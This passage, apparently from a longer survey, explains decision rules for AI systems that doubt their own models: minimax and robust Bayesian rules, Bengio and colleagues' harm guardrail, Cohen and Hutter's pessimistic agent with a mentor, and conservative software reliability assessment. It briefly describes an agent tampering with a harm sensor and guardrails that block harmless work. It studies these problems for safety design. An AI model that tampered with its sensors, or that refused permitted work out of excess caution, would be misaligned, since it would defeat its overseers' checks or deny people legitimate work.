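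Abraham Wald's 1950 version avoids this by choosing a complete rule before the data arrive. It scores each rule by its average loss over the data that each prior predicts, so a rule that estimates 12.4 from readings near 3 scores badly under priors that make such readings likely. If the set contains every possible prior, the minimax rule for the running example is again the estimator that uses no prior.

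In an April 2026 paper, Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, extends Wald's approach to doubts about the likelihood. His example is a regulator called Alice, who must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States after a trial held only in Pennsylvania. She has no prior for the drug's effect, and she doesn't know how well the effect in Pennsylvania represents the effect elsewhere. Adusumilli pairs every possible prior π with every likelihood m that satisfies

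```
average over π of D( m(x | θ) ‖ p(x | θ) )  ≤  K
```

where p is the likelihood Alice would normally use and K is the amount of misspecification she wants to guard against. The best rule minimizes the highest expected loss over all these pairs. He proves that the problem separates into two parts. Doubt about the likelihood replaces the loss with one that grows exponentially in it, and doubt about the prior becomes a search for the least favorable prior.

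For estimation and for approve-or-reject decisions with large samples, Alice's best rule for every K is to analyse the trial as if the likelihood were right. Adusumilli explains this by symmetry. The alternatives surround the assumed likelihood evenly, so guarding against an error in one direction increases exposure to the opposite error. If the instrument in the running example may read too high or too low by an unknown amount, no adjustment to the average improves the worst case.

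A larger K doesn't change the rule, but it increases the worst-case loss, and Alice could respond by holding another trial outside Pennsylvania. The symmetry would also fail if she knew something about the direction of the difference, for example that patients in Pennsylvania are healthier than average.

### Concern that grows when the model fits badly

With a fixed set, a system is equally cautious whether its hypotheses have predicted well or badly. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets the caution depend on the record. His agent has a list of models and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. It values an action by

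```
Σ (posterior weight of model q) × min over p [ expected utility under p + D(p‖q)/λ ]
```

For each model q, the minimum runs over all alternative distributions p of the outcome. An alternative under which the action does badly lowers the value, but the agent adds back a penalty for its distance from q. The number λ measures the agent's concern. Near zero, the penalty is prohibitive and the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility. As λ grows, the agent takes more distant alternatives into account. After t observations, Lanzani sets

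```
λ = (log-likelihood of the best alternative − log-likelihood of the best model) / (c t)
```

where c is a constant, and the best alternative comes from a much wider set than the agent's own list.

In his example, an agent can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails, or stay out and get 0. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent's two models give heads a probability of 90% or 40%. The 40% model is closer to the truth, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats per toss against 0.31 for the 90% model, so an ordinary Bayesian agent eventually bets on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per toss.

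The concerned agent also comes to favor the 40% model. But this model keeps predicting worse than the observed frequencies by 0.08 nats per toss, so λ settles at 0.08/c. The agent's valuation of the bet on tails falls below zero once λ exceeds ln 1.5 = 0.41, which happens for any c below 0.2. The agent then declines to bet, which avoids the loss of 0.2 per toss but misses the 0.2 that a bet on heads would gain. If the true frequency had been on its list, λ would have tended to zero and the agent would have bet on heads.

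Lanzani proves that, in general, a suitable c gives both properties up to any chosen margin. The agent's long-run average payoff is at least what the agent could guarantee whatever the outcome, and the agent does as well as the best action if one of its models is nearly right. If concern for misspecification grows systematically faster or more slowly than the average log-likelihood gap, the agent loses one of these properties in some problems.

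No single value of c works in every problem. In the machine insurance example, where the better-fitting hypothesis puts the breakdown rate at a tenth of its true value, the same calculation has the agent insuring for any c below about 2. This differs from 0.2 because the payoffs differ in size and the error is of a different kind, so a designer who doesn't know the error has to guess c.

The proof also assumes that one model fits best whatever the agent does, which excludes bandit problems. Lanzani writes that an extension to patient agents restores the guarantee of good performance in those problems under a correct model. When the best-fitting model depends on the action, the agent may alternate between cautious and bolder actions. Its models fit the outcomes of a cautious action well, so its concern about misspecification falls and it tries a bolder one. The models fit the bolder action's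 outcomes badly, so the agent returns to caution. Lanzani uses this to account for cycles in monetary policy, but if the bolder action did serious harm, the agent would repeat that harm in each cycle.

His agent is also no more careful than an ordinary one about errors that haven't shown up yet. If a model puts a machine's daily accident risk at 1 in 100,000 when the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the model still fits an accident-free record almost perfectly, so the agent's concern is close to zero just before the first accident.

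### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that can account for a hazard before it occurs. The guardrail accepts or rejects each action a system proposes. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. It then computes the probability of harm under every kept hypothesis and rejects the action if the highest probability exceeds a limit C.

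The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the computed maximum at any time, provided that

```
α < δ × (prior weight of the true hypothesis)
```

By Ville's inequality, the true hypothesis's weight then stays above α with at least that probability. Combined weights never exceed 1, so any hypothesis with weight above α stays in the kept set. The result holds for all proposed actions at once.

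If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, α must be below 10⁻⁸. The kept set can then contain up to a hundred million equally weighted hypotheses, and a single one that predicts harm can block an action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding this set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

The simulation used to test the guardrail has ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. An action's average reward is the number of its features that also appear in a hidden list, and the agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the episode, so the actions with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. The simulation ran for 10,000 episodes in each setting.

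When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the probability of harm over the posterior, though sometimes with more deaths and less reward. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 50%, but overestimated the risk of most safer actions.

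The experiment is a better test of the guardrail's drawbacks than of its benefits. The simulation draws the hidden list with equal probabilities, as the agent assumes, so the prior is correct. The posterior average is then already the right probability of harm given the data, and the prior has no error for extra caution to correct. A test with a prior that gave the true list too little weight would better show whether the guardrail protects against misspecification.

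The rule helps when the data can't separate two hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis describes when harm occurs and another describes when a sensor records harm. They agree as long as the sensor works, so no amount of data from a working sensor will favor the first, which is the one that matters. Bengio and colleagues point out that the guardrail keeps both hypotheses when α is small. If tampering with the sensor is harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

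### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier agent that doesn't need a definition of harm. The agent collects the most probable world-models until their combined posterior probability exceeds β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward among them. At each step, it lets a mentor act instead if a world-model and a model of the mentor, both sampled from its posterior, predict a reward well above the worst-case reward of its own policy, or if that worst-case reward is zero.

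The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. With probability at least

```
1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × prior weight of the true world-model)
```

the agent never causes E for the first time, though the mentor might. The proof uses a world-model that copies the true one until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Its prior weight is c_E times the weight of the truth. While E hasn't happened, both models predict the same data, so their relative weights never change. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the copy in its worst case and sees no value in causing E.

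This approach uses the same trap that makes Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior harmful, but for protection. It has the same side effect, because the theorem applies equally to good and bad events. A sufficiently pessimistic agent is just as unlikely to produce the first cure for a disease as it is to cause the first catastrophe of some kind, unless the mentor acts first.

The required β is extremely close to 1. If the true world-model has a prior weight of one in a million and c_E is 1%, a 99% guarantee needs 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹⁰. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long initial period and using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which would give the true model much more weight.

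The mentor also limits how much reward the agent forgoes. Like Mentee, the agent does at least as well as its mentor in the long run and asks for help less and less often. The agent can also outperform the mentor. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads always gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of ½, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. Pessimism doesn't rule out either action, because both have precedents.

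Bengio and colleagues mention such a mentor as a possible remedy for a guardrail that rejects too much. But the results on the mentor set no limit on how long the agent might need help, which could be longer than anyone is willing to provide it. The agent also can't be run exactly unless its list of models is very simple.

### Conservative Bayesian inference in safety assurance

Engineers who assess safety-critical software use a more practical version of the worst-case approach. An assessor of a nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, wants to know the probability of failure per demand, which is the chance that the software fails to respond correctly the next time the reactor needs it. The assessor may have good evidence for a few statements about this probability, but not for a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others have developed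 since 2011, the assessor writes down only those statements and uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favorable conclusion. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relate the method to the sensitivity analysis of sets of priors.

Strigini and Povyakalo studied the simplest case in 2013. The assessor believes with probability p that the software has no faults at all, and says nothing about how unreliable it is otherwise. Suppose p is 90% and the software has handled k demands without failure. If the worst prior puts the remaining 10% on a failure probability x, the probability that the next m demands succeed is

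```
( 0.9 + 0.1 (1 − x)^(k+m) ) / ( 0.9 + 0.1 (1 − x)^k )
```

The worst x is an intermediate value, because software that fails often would already have failed, and software that almost never fails is unlikely to fail in the next m demands. For k = m = 1,000, the probability of success is lowest at x = 0.0007, or about one failure in 1,400 demands, where it is 97.4%. After 10,000 successful demands, the lowest probability would be 99.6%. The assessor can claim these figures without estimating how often faulty software would fail.

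Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for any number of stated intervals and compare the result with a uniform prior. An assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 demands without failure to conclude that the next 46 will succeed with a probability of 99%. A more cautious assessor takes only three statements from the same prior:

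| Probability of failure per demand | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| at most 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| between that and 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099% |
| above 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |

To reach the same conclusion, this assessor needs 46,861 demands without failure, about ten times as many. By their formula, the worst prior puts all 99.99% on a failure probability of about 2.4 in 10,000. Software that unreliable would still handle 4,602 demands without failure a third of the time. The uniform prior spreads the same 99.99% over all values up to 1, and a few successes rule out most of those. This amounts to a strong, unstated belief that failure probabilities of a few in 10,000 are rare, even though the prior looks uninformative.

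Salako and Muhammad emphasize that conservatism is relative to the claim, so a different claim about the same software has a different worst prior. For example, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) looks for the prior that gives the least support to an upper limit on the failure probability. An assessor can't assume that the worst prior for a claim about the next 46 demands is also the worst for that limit.

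If one demand fails during testing, the number of demands needed rises to 9,229 under the uniform prior and to 52,320 under the three statements. In Strigini and Povyakalo's case, a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, however many demands succeeded. The failure rules out fault-free software, and the assessor's stated beliefs don't exclude software that nearly always fails. Salako and Muhammad defend this result, arguing that the method can be only as optimistic as the stated beliefs justify. They also warn that all these figures are calculated for independent demands, and that small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

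### The price of caution

Cautious rules can prevent a system from collecting the evidence that would make caution unnecessary. The machine in the earlier example has a daily explosion risk of 10% with prior probability 1%, and of 0.1% otherwise. Its average risk is about 0.2% a day, so a system with a 1% limit on average daily risk would run it. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail with δ = 5% needs an α below 0.0005. With α = 0.0004, it keeps the 10% hypothesis and rejects the machine on the first day.

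After 31 days of running without an explosion, the 10% hypothesis would drop out of the kept set and the guardrail would allow the machine to run. But the guardrail keeps the machine idle, so it never collects this evidence. If the prior is right, the guardrail permanently idles 99 low-risk machines for every dangerous one it stops. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage an explosion would do, which the guardrail doesn't take into account. Records from similar machines, or a trial run where an explosion would do no damage, could provide the missing evidence.

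A longer list of hypotheses makes deadlock more likely. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. The guardrail will reject every untested action if each one is disastrous under some hypothesis with enough weight. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

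Overestimating the truth's prior weight causes the opposite failure, which is harder to notice. Suppose a designer thinks this weight is one in a million and sets α just below 10⁻⁸ to keep the chance of failure under 1%. If the actual weight is one in ten million, the same α only guarantees that the chance of failure is under about 10%. If it is one in a hundred million, α guarantees nothing. The guardrail still returns a highest probability of harm for every action, and its output doesn't show that the true hypothesis has dropped out of the kept set.

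A safety assessor's stated beliefs carry the same risk. An assessor might state a 90% belief that software is fault-free when the evidence justifies only 50%. After 1,000 successful demands, the probability that the next 1,000 also succeed is then guaranteed to be at least 83%, not 97.4%. The assessor can't tell from the 1,000 successes which belief was justified, because the record is the same in both cases.
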